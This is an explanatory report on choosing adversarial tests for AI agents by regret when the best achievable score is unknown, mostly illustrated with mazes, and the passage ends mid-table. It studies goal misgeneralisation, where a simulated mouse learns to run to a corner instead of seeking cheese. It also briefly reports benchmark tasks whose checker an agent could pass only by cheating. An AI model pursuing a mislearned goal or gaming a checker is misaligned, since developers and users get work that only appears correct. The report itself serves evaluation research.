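# Choosing adversarial tests for AI systems when the best achievable score is unknown

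## The problem: a low score without a known maximum

An adversarial evaluation suite is a set of tests that evaluators choose because an AI system does badly on them. A system with a good average score can still fail badly in particular situations, so developers of robots, game-playing programs, image classifiers and language models use these suites to find such failures before release. But a low score exposes a weakness only if a better score was possible, and for most tests nobody knows the best possible score.

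This report uses mazes as a running example. The *agent* is the system under evaluation, here a program that moves through a grid one square at a time and has to reach a goal square before it runs out of steps. A *test* is one maze, with its walls, start, goal and step limit; elsewhere a test might be an exam question, a programming task or a starting position in a simulated football match. (Much of the technical literature calls a test a "level".) A *suite* is a set of tests, with weights if some count more than others. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing its next move. The policy or the maze may involve chance, so evaluators run the agent many times and average the results. The *score* J(a,t) of agent a on test t is here the share of attempts in which the agent reaches the goal.

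The *best achievable score*, or optimum, is the highest expected score that any agent in a stated comparison class could reach on the test. The usual symbol for it is J*(t). *Regret* is the part of it that the agent left unclaimed:

regret(a,t) = J*(t) − J(a,t)

An agent's regret depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a maze has five identical corridors leading from the start, with the goal at the end of a random one on each attempt, and the step limit leaves time to try three. An agent that sees only the squares around it can expect to score at most 0.6, while a program with a map of the whole maze succeeds every time. An agent that scores 0.5 therefore has a regret of 0.1 against agents with the same view and 0.5 against programs with the map, but it could have gained at most 0.1 by acting differently.

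Evaluators can work out the optimum for some mazes. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tests models that take in both images and text on mazes from a pool of 214. The researchers validated every maze and know the length of its shortest solution, which ranges from 9 to 106 actions. They set the step limit at three times that length. Of 150 attempts in the main evaluation, 139 ended because the agent had gone 30 steps in a row without changing its position, its inventory or any mechanism in the maze. Because each maze has a known solution well within the step limit, those failures can't be explained by an unreachable goal or too few steps.

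Few tests have a known best achievable score. *No Regrets* (2024), a study of ways to approximate regret, calls computing regret exactly intractable in complex settings, because it requires the optimal policy for every level.

### Three readings of a low score

An agent may score 0 on a maze because it is weak and misses a route that another agent would find. It may also score 0 because no agent could score higher, either because walls close off the goal or because the step limit is shorter than the shortest route. Or the test may be faulty. For example, the agent may reach the goal while the program that records the results checks the wrong square. An evaluator who has only the score cannot tell these cases apart.

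Knowing the best achievable score would show whether an agent scored low because it is weak or because the maze is sealed. It would not reveal the broken checker, because regret, the best achievable score minus the agent's score, is calculated from the same faulty scores. On that test, an agent that wanders to the wrong square scores 1, so the best achievable score is 1. An agent that correctly walks to the goal scores 0 and therefore has the largest possible regret.

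The fullest count so far of how often each reading applies comes from Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examined the production record of 639 scored tasks and found 125 that no ordinary attempt had ever passed. It put each of these through a fixed order of checks. The task author's own reference solution failed on 14 tasks, and computing infrastructure caused at least half of the failures on 8 more. Another 4 had a checker that an agent could get past only by cheating. For 21, the record held too little evidence to show that a solution would pass. On the remaining 78 tasks, 62% of the 125, the reference solution passed and every agent failed.

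Two of the tasks scored 0% for different reasons. On *iron-codex*, agents failed all 33 attempts, although the reference solution works, and the median attempt produced about 275,000 tokens (word fragments) of output. On *pipeline-tied-weights*, infrastructure failures ended all 18 attempts before the agent had done any substantial work.

Even the 78 are weaker evidence than they look. For 53 of them, the record contains only one run of the reference solution. A passing run also shows only that the task has a solution the checker accepts, and the agents may still have failed because of an incidental set-up problem. The 62% comes from one benchmark, whose reviewers rejected many tasks for being too easy. A search for failures also tends to pick up faulty test items. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found wrong labels on 61% of the photographs that all 66 image classifiers in one comparison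 got wrong, compared with 11.1% of the whole set.

A low score can reflect both a weak agent and a broken test. The rubric in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) classifies a failure as the agent's error if the agent ignored a clearly stated requirement, and as the task's fault if the agent would have had to guess what the hidden checks test. The rubric still classifies the task as faulty if the agent's solution was also wrong for other reasons. So when a weak agent fails a broken test, the failure is not evidence that the agent is weak.

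### Four tests

Four mazes illustrate how the choice of criterion matters. In maze A, a wall closes off the goal. Maze B is the one with five corridors. Maze C has an open route, which the agent misses in three attempts out of ten. Maze D is large and tangled, and nobody has worked out the best achievable score. A *reference agent*, another program used to prove that a score is achievable, reaches the goal of maze D in 30% of its attempts, so the best achievable score is at least 0.3. The only proven upper limit is the trivial one of 1.0, which means success on every attempt.

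| Test | Agent's score | Best achievable score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.2 | between 0.3 and 1.0 | between 0.1 and 0.8 |

*Worst-score selection* picks the tests with the lowest scores, regardless of what score was achievable. It therefore picks A first, although A is useless to developers because every agent scores 0 on it, which leaves them nothing to fix. It ranks C last of the four, even though the agent loses three attempts in ten there that it could have won. Ranking by regret reverses the order of A, B and C, putting C first with 0.3, then B with 0.1, and dropping A, whose regret is 0.

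Regret has to be read alongside the score, because a maze that the agent has mastered also has a regret of 0 and should not be grouped with A. *SPADE* (2026), a system that generates practice environments for language-model agents, makes this distinction by running the agent with and without a hint. If the hint makes a large difference, the environment is solvable and the agent has not yet learned to solve it. If the hint makes little difference, the agent has either mastered the environment or fails even with the hint, and its score shows which.

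We can't rank D yet. The reference agent's score shows that our agent fell short of the best achievable score by at least 0.1, and the upper limit shows that it fell short by at most 0.8. D belongs above C if the best achievable score on D is more than 0.5, and below C if it is less. Recording the gap as 0.1 assumes that no agent can beat the reference agent, while recording it as 0.8 assumes that some agent could solve the maze every time. Better references or tighter limits can narrow the range, but an evaluator who has to choose before then needs a rule for choosing under uncertainty.

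Tests like D are common. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) compared fourteen training methods on five simulated four-legged robots. On random terrain at full difficulty, the best method succeeded on 43% of levels with one robot and 19% with another, but no method exceeded 5% with the other three. Those three robots may be unable to cross such ground, or the fourteen methods may share a weakness, since they all train the same kind of controller. The success rates are consistent with either explanation. Gilewicz and colleagues used terrain at a quarter of full difficulty for their headline comparison.

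### What rides on the choice

The harm a badly chosen test does depends on the suite's purpose. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a scheme for documenting evaluations, distinguishes evaluations that guide development, help buyers select between models, check readiness for deployment, or serve research. It notes that the design priorities for these purposes often conflict. For example, development favours speed and diagnostic detail, while deployment favours caution.

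Developers who use a suite to find weaknesses can tolerate a few tests like A. Someone looks at the failure, sees the wall around the goal and moves on, having lost some time. Sealed mazes become a real problem for these developers when there are so many that the suite has no room for C.

An unsolvable test gives every agent the same score of 0, which leaves their ranking unchanged but shrinks the differences between their averages. If two agents' averages over ten tests differ by 0.2, adding ten sealed mazes to the suite reduces the difference to 0.1, which sampling noise can more easily hide. Faulty tests are worse for comparing agents because they can reverse the order of two agents by giving credit to the one whose errors happen to match what the checker expects.

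When an evaluator is deciding whether to deploy a system, overlooking a weakness is the more serious error. The evaluator therefore has reason to keep D, because its optimum might be high, whereas someone ranking agents might leave D out until more is known. Regret is also limited as a guide to deployment, because a delivery robot that faces an impassable route fails to deliver the parcel even if its regret is 0.

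### Unsupervised environment design

Much of the method for choosing tests by regret comes from research on training. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its policy to collect more of them (the total reward from an attempt is its *return*). Such agents easily become too accustomed to the environments they practised in. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed *unsupervised environment design*, which automates the choice of practice environments. The developer supplies an environment with some features left open, such as the positions of the walls, and an algorithm fills them in for each new level to suit the agent's current policy.

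In their maze experiments, the algorithm was a learning program called the *adversary*, which placed the agent, then the goal, then the obstacles one at a time. When the adversary was rewarded for the agent's low return, which is an automatic form of worst-score selection, it had an incentive to wall in the goal. A second experiment, with a simulated one-legged hopper, had a similar result. After the experimenters removed the cap on the forces the adversary could apply to the joints, the agent's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training.

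PAIRED addresses this problem by adding a second learning agent, the antagonist, and rewarding the adversary with the difference between the two agents' returns. Jaques and Dennis (2021) call this difference the regret in *PAIRED*, a plain-language account of the method. In a sealed maze both agents get nothing, so the adversary gets nothing either. It therefore has to look for mazes that one agent can solve and the other cannot.

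Whether training on high-regret levels produces better agents is still disputed. In a hand-built labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% after worst-score training and 0% after training on random mazes. But when Gilewicz and colleagues compared fourteen methods on four-legged robots, the original form of PAIRED was among the best only for the one robot on which all fourteen scored nearly the same. Evaluators don't need to wait for this dispute to be settled, because regret can be a good guide to where an agent falls short even if training on high-regret levels doesn't work well.

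The set-up carries over to finished agents with little change. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) applied it to TiZero, a program that had learned simulated football over 45 days of training. Their levels were starting positions for the players and the ball, and they searched for positions from which some reference policy did better than TiZero. A nominally weaker policy outperformed TiZero on about 90% of the levels the search produced. From some of these positions, TiZero shot into its own goal while the reference policies counterattacked. Each estimate rests on only four repetitions of a game that involves a good deal of chance, so luck may account for some of the 90%. But where a weaker policy reliably does better from the same position, a low maximum cannot explain TiZero's low score.

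Other parts of the training literature need more care when applied to testing. A trainer wants levels from which the agent can learn soon, so several methods favour levels that the agent solves some of the time, a property that *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) and related work call learnability. For a tester, a level on which the agent always fails and other agents succeed is close to ideal, yet its learnability score would be zero. Mistakes also last longer in a test suite. A trainer who overestimates the regret of one level wastes some practice before the curriculum moves on, whereas a bad test in a fixed suite affects every score computed from that suite. But the agent being tested no longer changes, so the tester has time to run it repeatedly on a doubtful test and to bring in more reference agents.

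## Regret as the standard for choosing tests

An evaluator can use regret both to choose tests and to compare agents. To find one agent's weaknesses, the evaluator ranks the available tests by that agent's regret and keeps those at the top. To compare several agents, the evaluator finds each agent's largest regret on any test and prefers the agent for which this number is smallest. The second rule is *minimax regret*. If T is the set of available tests and Π is the comparison class, then:

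J*(t) = the largest J(b,t) of any agent b in Π

first test to choose for agent a = the t in T with the largest J*(t) − J(a,t)

preferred agent = the a whose largest J*(t) − J(a,t), over all t in T, is smallest

In mazes A, B and C, our agent scored 0, 0.5 and 0.7, with regrets of 0, 0.1 and 0.3. Suppose a second agent scores 0, 0.4 and 0.9, with regrets of 0, 0.2 and 0.1. Minimax regret favours the second agent, because its largest regret is 0.2 and the first agent's is 0.3. Comparing worst scores gives a tie, since both agents score 0 in maze A, which is sealed. If the evaluator drops that maze, the worst-score rule favours the first agent, whose lowest remaining score is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the second.

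Both uses of regret come from the theory of decisions under ignorance, where the person choosing cannot assign probabilities to the possible situations. Dennis and colleagues match three ways of choosing training environments to three classical rules. Training on random environments corresponds to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats every situation as equally likely. Training against an adversary that pushes the agent's score down corresponds to Abraham Wald's rule, published in 1950, of picking the option whose worst outcome is best. PAIRED approximates the rule Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, which is to minimise the largest regret.

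Dennis and colleagues also prove that ranking agents and choosing environments are nearly the same problem. For any reasonable ranking of policies in a finite setting, they construct a rule that gives each policy its own mix of environments, so that the policies' average scores on those mixes reproduce the ranking. A ranking is reasonable mainly if it never places a policy above another whose worst result beats its best. For minimax regret, the mix combines the policy's highest-regret environment with a baseline distribution, in proportions that depend on the size of that regret. An evaluator therefore can't rank agents by their raw scores on their own highest-regret tests. An agent that scores 0.7 where 1.0 was possible has more regret than one that scores 0.5 where 0.6 was possible.

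### Impossible tests, added points and rescaling

An impossible test produces zero regret only if every agent in the comparison class gets the same score on it. If that score is c, the best achievable score is also c, so the regret is c − c = 0. But if a maze deducts a point for every collision with a wall, a clumsy agent has positive regret even when the goal is sealed off, because a more careful agent would have lost fewer points. That regret is evidence about collisions, not about whether the agent can find a goal.

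Adding a constant to a test's scores also leaves regret unchanged. If every agent receives b extra points on test t, agent a's regret becomes (J*(t) + b) − (J(a,t) + b), and the two b's cancel. This holds even when b differs from test to test. Worst-score selection, however, is affected by such constants. If an evaluator gives every agent an extra point for entering maze B, B moves down the list of lowest scores, although no agent's behaviour has changed.

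Multiplying the scores in one test by a constant can change how the tests rank by regret. Our agent's regret is 0.3 in maze C and 0.1 in maze B. If reaching the goal is worth ten points in maze B but still one point in maze C, the regret in B rises to 1.0 and B ranks above C. This problem is easy to overlook when every score is a success rate from 0 to 1, but when a suite also includes game points, profits or distances, the choice of units can determine which tests rank highest.

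The usual remedy is to divide the regret by the range of achievable scores. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, describe one such measure from earlier work, normalised regret, which is the gap to the best achievable value divided by the gap between the best and the worst. Here are the results for the four mazes, where the worst possible score is 0:

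| Test | Agent's score | Regret | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | undefined (0 divided by 0) |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.2 | between 0.1 and 0.8 | between 0.33 and 0.8 |

Normalising ranks D above C whatever D's true optimum is, which plain regret could not do. But it measures the share of the available points that the agent missed rather than the number of points. An agent that scores 0.01 where 0.02 was possible has a normalised regret of 0.5, well above its normalised regret in maze C, although it missed only one success in a hundred attempts. The formula also uses the optimum twice, so it doesn't help an evaluator who doesn't know the optimum. Some researchers replace the optimum with a known score. Marklund and colleagues mention a scale for game-playing agents on which 0 is the score of an agent that acts at random and 1 is the score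 of a human player. That scale puts different games in comparable units, but an agent can score above 1.

### Regret against the worst case

Dennis and colleagues prove that every policy minimax regret selects will succeed on all tests where success is possible, provided two conditions hold. At least one policy must succeed on all of those tests, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure must be wider than the spread of scores within either group.

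The policy that succeeds on every solvable test always has a regret below the gap, G. Its score can fall short of the best possible score only by the difference between two successes on a solvable test, or between two failures on an unsolvable one. A minimax-regret policy's largest regret is no higher than this policy's, so it is also below G. Any policy that fails a solvable test has a regret of at least G on that test, so a minimax-regret policy can't fail one.

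Wald's rule offers no such guarantee. In one of their examples, the first policy earns 0 in both situations, while the second earns 100 in one and −1 in the other. Wald's rule selects the first policy because its worst score is higher. The largest regret is 100 for the first policy and 1 for the second, so Savage's rule selects the second. Choosing the highest average can also rule out a policy that guarantees success. In another example, such a policy averages 75 points over five equally likely situations, while five policies without that guarantee average 80.

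Randomness creates a subtler problem for the worst-case rule. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, study models that have to work on several possible data distributions. The common approach, distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the model's worst expected error, or *risk*, on any of the distributions. Their first proposition shows how this can go wrong, using two sources of numbers and two candidate estimates of the sources' averages. The first source always produces 0.1. The second is a fair coin that produces 0 or 1, so its average is 0.5. The candidates are 0.3 and 0.6, and the risk is the expected squared error. (Low risk is good, so regret here is the candidate's risk minus the lowest risk available.)

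| Estimate | Risk, constant source | Risk, coin | Worst risk | Regret, constant source | Regret, coin | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

The worst-case rule selects 0.6 because its worst risk is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3. But 0.6 is a terrible estimate for a source that always produces 0.1. That error doesn't affect the choice because both estimates have their highest risk on the coin. Even a perfect estimate of the coin's average has an expected squared error of 0.25, since no fixed number can predict individual tosses. The choice therefore depends on how much each estimate adds to that 0.25, which is 0.04 for 0.3 and 0.01 for 0.6. Regret removes the 0.25 by subtracting the lowest risk that either estimate achieves on each source. The minimax-regret rule then selects 0.3, whose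 worst regret is 0.03, compared with 0.21 for 0.6.

*Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (Hastings, Jung and colleagues, 2024) explains why subtracting the best achievable error works for squared error in general. Expected squared error is the squared distance between the prediction and the true average, plus the variance of the data around that average. The variance is the same for every model, so a modeller can ignore it when there is only one distribution. When there are several, the variance differs between them, and the worst-case rule mostly depends on the noisiest one. The paper shows that minimising the worst regret is equivalent to minimising the worst squared distance from the truth, measured relative to the best available model for each distribution.

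The same thing happens when an evaluator selects tests by low score. Even excellent players get mediocre results in games that depend heavily on dice, so the suite fills with dice games and leaves out games of skill that the agent plays badly. Subtracting the best achievable score corrects for the dice, if that score is known. Agarwal and Zhang's method estimates the corresponding figure by fitting a separate model to each distribution, and Hastings and colleagues note that the method's running time grows in proportion to the number of distributions.

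Agarwal and Zhang also give a case in which the worst-case rule arguably chooses better. Three models have these risks on two distributions, where ε is a tiny number:

| Model | Risk on first distribution | Risk on second distribution | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 + ε | 0.4 | 0.5 + ε |

Minimax regret selects model 2, although model 3 is almost exactly as good on the first distribution and far better on the second. This happens because model 1 does perfectly on the first distribution and fails completely on the second. Neither of the other models comes close to its score on the first distribution, so the tiny difference ε between them there decides the choice. If model 1 were not in the comparison class, model 3 would win. Agarwal and Zhang think this can happen in practice when the best model differs greatly between distributions,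 perhaps because each has overfitted to its own data. Subtracting the optimum protects against noise, but it also gives a lot of influence to models that excel on one test and are useless on others.

### Finding agents that learned the wrong goal

A good average score can hide a serious fault if the situations that expose it are rare. In *goal misgeneralisation*, for example, an agent learns to pursue something other than what its designer intended, but still does well in training because the two aims usually coincide. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies a simulated mouse that has to find cheese in a maze. In most of the training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so a mouse that always runs to the corner earns nearly as much reward as one that looks for the cheese. The fault appears only in mazes where the cheese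 is somewhere else.

They compare training to maximise average return over the training mazes with training to minimise expected regret on whichever mix of mazes is worst for the agent. Because real training never reaches the exact optimum, their theorems concern agents that come within a small amount ε of it.

The first theorem shows that a mouse trained to maximise average return can still have the fault. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in a share α of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, the mouse counts as nearly optimal. Suppose that after deployment such mazes make up a share β, and that the mouse loses more than C in each. Its average loss is then more than βC. If α = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.9, the mouse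 loses at most 0.01 on average in training and more than 0.9 after deployment.

Under the second theorem, an agent within ε of minimax expected regret has an expected regret of at most ε on any mix of mazes, including the mix it meets in deployment. The theorem applies when the agent sees the whole maze, so that a single policy can act optimally in every maze and the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. If the agent sees only part of the maze, the bound rises to ε plus the smallest worst-case regret that a single policy can achieve. Both the theory and the experiments also require that the trainer can generate mazes with the cheese away from the corner and that the rewards in those mazes are correct.

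Worst-score training doesn't provide the same protection. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that it can still produce goal misgeneralisation when some situations have a low maximum return. One such situation can determine the agent's worst score by itself, so training gives the agent no incentive to improve in the situations where it pursues the wrong goal.

Their experiments used three small grid worlds. In the first, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the corner. In the second, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and in the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. The researchers varied the share of training mazes that exposed the wrong goal from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the agents only on such mazes. With ordinary training on random samples, agents in the corner and chest worlds learned the wrong goal until the share reached about 10%. In the dish world,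 1% was enough to prevent this.

The regret-based methods store high-regret mazes and return to them repeatedly. In the corner world, all of them learned the right goal when 1% of mazes exposed the problem. The most flexible method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored mazes. When the researchers calculated each maze's true optimum with a graph algorithm, ACCEL was robust in all three worlds, even when only one maze in 100,000 exposed the problem. This is encouraging for evaluators because a random suite of a few hundred mazes would probably contain no such maze.

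The results were worse when the researchers replaced the true optimum with an estimate, the highest return the agent had ever achieved in the maze. In the keys-and-chests environment, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. The mazes that expose the wrong goal there have many keys and few chests, so an agent rarely gets a high return by chance. The estimated optimum stays too low, the estimated regret is small, and ACCEL skips the mazes the agent needs to train on. ACCEL also depended on having such mazes in its pool, since the standard edits could not create new ones. When the researchers allowed edits that could, the agent learned the right goal even from a pool that initially contained none.

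### Regret that the agent cannot remove

The guarantees above rely on some agent doing well on every test at once. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where no agent can. Two T-shaped mazes look identical to the agent, but the goal is at the end of the left arm in one and the right arm in the other. Reaching the goal earns 1, and choosing the wrong arm earns −1.

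In each maze the best possible score is 1, because some policy always turns the correct way. But our agent has to behave the same way in both. If it turns left with probability p, its regret is 2(1 − p) in the left-hand maze and 2p in the right-hand one. The larger of these is smallest when p is one half, where both equal 1, so training cannot reduce the agent's worst-case regret below 1.

The candidate tests might also include ordinary mazes that give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. An agent's regret in these mazes is at most 0.9, so an agent that guesses in the T-mazes has a maximum regret of 1.0 whether it solves every ordinary maze or none of them. The two outcomes are therefore equal under minimax regret. An evaluator who chooses tests from highest regret to lowest would also pick the two T-mazes, where the developers have nothing to fix, before any ordinary maze.

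Beukman and colleagues call the effect on training *regret stagnation*. They demonstrated it using exact regret, so poor estimates did not cause it. In a mixture of T-mazes and ordinary mazes, a standard regret-based method trained its agents almost exclusively on T-mazes, and they did poorly on ordinary ones. Another experiment used a game with 64 levers, only one of which was correct. In some levels the agent could see which lever was correct, and in others it had to guess, for rewards and penalties ten times as large. The standard method trained its agents almost entirely on the guessing levels, and they then failed even when they could see the correct lever.

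Their remedy, *Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret*, works through the tests in rounds. The first round finds a minimax-regret policy and the tests an adversary would concentrate on, here the T-mazes. It then holds the policy's behaviour fixed for every sequence of observations and actions possible on those tests. The next round minimises the largest regret on the remaining tests without changing the fixed behaviour, and the process repeats until no tests remain. They prove that the final policy still satisfies minimax regret over the whole set, and that no round increases the largest regret on the tests still left.

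The improvement was large in their experiments. Agents trained in rounds solved every lever level with a visible answer, and did as well as guessing allows when the answer was hidden. In tests on four simulated robots, some levels required an arbitrary action that the agent could not know. Compared with the standard method, the new one raised the average return from −50 to 257 for the four-legged "ant" and from 126 to 344 for the two-legged "walker".

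However, Beukman and colleagues built these environments to contain a lot of irreducible regret. They acknowledge that it hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy could do well on every level and partly because imperfect estimates of regret make the problem less severe. Their algorithm also has to determine whether a sequence of observations could have occurred on an earlier set of levels. They could do this exactly in their own environments, but it may be impractical elsewhere. Fixed behaviour can also worsen performance. If an ordinary maze begins with the same view as a T-maze, the agent has to act there as it does in the T-maze, even if another action would be better.

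### Stating the comparison class

Comparing the agent only with agents that have the same view isn't enough to deal with the T-mazes. A policy that always turns left has the same view as our agent and scores 1 in the left-hand maze, while one that always turns right scores 1 in the other. Each policy just happens to suit one test, but taking the best score on each test separately gives credit to both.

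The evaluator also has to treat tests that the agent can't tell apart as a single test. If the two T-mazes become one test in which the goal is equally likely to be on either side, every policy has an expected score of 0, so the best achievable score and our agent's regret are both 0. Maze B already works this way, because the goal moves to a random corridor on each attempt. But to merge tests, the evaluator has to choose probabilities, which minimax regret was supposed to avoid. If the goal is on the left 80% of the time, always turning left earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and an agent that picks each side half the time has a regret of 0.6.

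A reported regret means little unless the evaluator says what the competing agents can see, how many steps they have, and whether the comparison can use a different specialist for each test. The right choices depend on the suite's purpose. A developer who can't change a robot's sensors wants to compare its controller with others that use the same sensors. A buyer deciding whether to pay for better sensors wants to compare the robot's controller with one that has the map.

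Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* that how the competitors learned also matters. They were training a learning rule, a program that itself trains agents, and wanted practice levels that would make the rule work well on unfamiliar games. They scored each level by the difference in performance between an agent trained with their rule and a stronger competitor. In one version, the competitor was an agent trained with A2C, a standard hand-designed learning algorithm. In another, it was the optimal policy, which they could calculate exactly because the practice levels were simple grid worlds.

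Jackson and colleagues found that rules trained on levels chosen with the optimal policy did significantly worse than rules trained on levels chosen with the A2C agent. This held on all four of the games they used from Min-Atar, a set of simplified Atari games, over ten runs each. They suggest that the optimal policy picks out artificially difficult levels, because it does not reflect how long an agent needs to learn. They did not test this explanation directly, but it fits a further comparison, in which competitors trained with A2C or a similar algorithm, PPO, gave better results than either a random competitor or an expert one.

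This result concerns training, so it isn't evidence against using regret as a standard for evaluation. Jackson and colleagues also define regret against the best possible learning rule, which has to train an agent from scratch in a limited time. The optimal policy doesn't have to be trained, so its score overstates what any learning rule could have achieved. If an evaluator wants to find out what a better-designed agent could do after the same amount of training, comparing a new agent with a perfect solution will overstate the answer in the same way.

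They also ranked 10,000 levels by the difference from the A2C agent and trained new rules on the highest-ranked levels. These rules beat rules trained on the same number of random levels, but their advantage shrank as the number of levels grew, because each added level came from further down the ranking. An evaluator who enlarges a test suite in this way should expect the suite's average regret to fall.

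### Missed benefits and harm

Marklund and colleagues object to the optimum as a reference point for a different reason. Two agents can fall equally far short of the best possible result even though one does a lot of good and the other does damage. Suppose the best possible result on one test is 10 points, doing without the agent gives 0, and the agent scores 4. On another test the best possible result is 3, doing without the agent again gives 0, and the agent scores −3. The regret is 6 on both tests, although the first agent did better than having no agent and the second did worse.

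They propose *baseline value* as the dividing line between benefit and harm. This is the expected value, by the designer's preferences, of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. Performance below the baseline is harmful but not necessarily catastrophic, since a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below it. To measure how bad a harmful result is, they add a second reference point, *orthogonal value*, which is the expected value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. Formally, these events are a sequence of states that is statistically independent of the designer's preferences and drawn from the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one with the shortest computer program.

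With V for the agent's expected performance, they call it η-catastrophic, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

At η = 0, the threshold is the baseline. At η = 1, reaching the threshold means the agent has undone everything that made the existing situation better than an arbitrary one. In the grid-world example, people have already moved the world to a good state and would go on improving it. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the state people have already reached and 3.7 from further improvement. The orthogonal value is 0. An agent's performance counts as 0.5-catastrophic if it brings the value down to 3.9 or less.

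Marklund and colleagues illustrate the idea with Minecraft, a block-building game. A person has spent a long time building a city and is about to bring in an AI assistant. A world of randomly chosen blocks would almost certainly contain no city, so its value is close to what would remain if the assistant destroyed everything. The worst possible world would have an even lower value. For a designer terrified of spiders, it might be a city made entirely of giant ones. Marklund and colleagues reject the worst case as a reference point because only a malicious agent would aim for it, and they are concerned with agents that cause damage while pursuing some other goal. They also reject the score of an agent that acts at random, because the damage such an agent does depends on the environment. It would barely affect the Minecraft city but could wreck everything in a more fragile environment.

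The objection is strongest against treating a large regret as a sign of danger. A small regret does limit harm. If the comparison class includes an agent that does nothing, and doing nothing has the same effect as not deploying an agent, the optimum is at least as high as the baseline. An agent with a regret of 0.1 can then fall at most 0.1 below the baseline. The guarantee that Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove for minimax expected regret limits harm in the same way, even though they measure performance against an optimal policy.

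Orthogonal value would be hard to use for choosing individual tests. Marklund and colleagues define it as an average over the designer's uncertainty about the environment and about their own preferences, so it describes a whole deployment. It also depends on the programming language used, although they expect all the common languages to give similar results. They argue only informally that it matches an intuitive idea of catastrophe in Minecraft. Baseline value is easier to adapt. In a simulator, an evaluator can run a test without the agent and report the result next to the regret. In the mazes this adds no information, because the result without an agent is always 0 and no agent can score less. But if an agent manages files, money or machinery, the same regret can mean either work left undone or damage to something that was working.

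## Estimating the best achievable score with reference agents

An evaluator who can't calculate the best achievable score on a test can still show that it is at least a certain number, by finding another agent that reaches that number. The evaluator runs one or more reference agents on the test, takes the highest of their expected scores, and subtracts the score of the agent under evaluation:

estimated regret(a,t) = the largest J(b,t) of any reference agent b − J(a,t)

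If every reference agent belongs to the comparison class, none of them can score above the optimum, so the estimate can't exceed the true regret. The estimate is negative when every reference agent does worse than the tested agent. It can then be rounded up to 0, because the tested agent also belongs to the comparison class and so its true regret can't be negative.

A positive estimate proves that the agent could have done better, and better references can only raise the estimate. An estimate of zero is much less informative, because it may mean either that the agent has reached the optimum or that the references have the same weakness as the agent.

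All this assumes that the evaluator knows the expected scores, but in practice the evaluator can only estimate them from samples. In maze D the reference agent scores 0.3 and our agent 0.2. If the 0.3 comes from 3 successes in 10 attempts, the reference agent's true success rate could plausibly be as low as 0.09 (the lower limit at 95% confidence). With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the lower limit rises to about 0.22. So it takes roughly a hundred attempts to show that the reference agent is better than ours, even if we know our agent's score exactly.

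Almost anything that can attempt the test can serve as a reference, including an earlier version of the agent, a hand-written program or a person. Some training methods use the agent's best return so far (MaxMC). For simple tests, a solver can compute the best achievable score.

### The best of several runs

PAIRED uses a second learning agent, the antagonist, as its reference. Dennis and colleagues let the antagonist and the agent in training, the protagonist, attempt each new maze several times. They then subtract the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return. With M attempts each, the formula is:

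estimated regret = the largest of the antagonist's M returns − the average of the protagonist's M returns

They found that using the antagonist's best return made the adversary's reward less noisy and a more accurate measure of whether it had built difficult but solvable mazes.

The formula is biased as a measurement, though, because it compares the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average. Suppose the two agents are identical, each reaches the goal half the time, and the antagonist gets four attempts. It fails all four with probability (1/2)⁴ = 0.0625, so its best return is 1 with probability 0.9375. The protagonist averages 0.5. The expected estimate is therefore 0.9375 − 0.5 = 0.4375, even though neither agent is better. More attempts increase the error, and with ten each the expected estimate is 0.499.

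How far this misstates the regret depends on where the chance comes from. If the maze is fixed and only the agent's choices vary, one success reveals a route, and a policy that repeated the same moves would succeed every time. The optimum is then 1 and the true regret is 0.5, so 0.4375 is slightly too low. In maze B, however, the goal moves between five corridors, and a success may only mean that the agent happened to pick the right ones. Here are the expected estimates when the antagonist is an exact copy of our agent and has four attempts:

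| Test | Agent's score | True regret | Expected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.44 |
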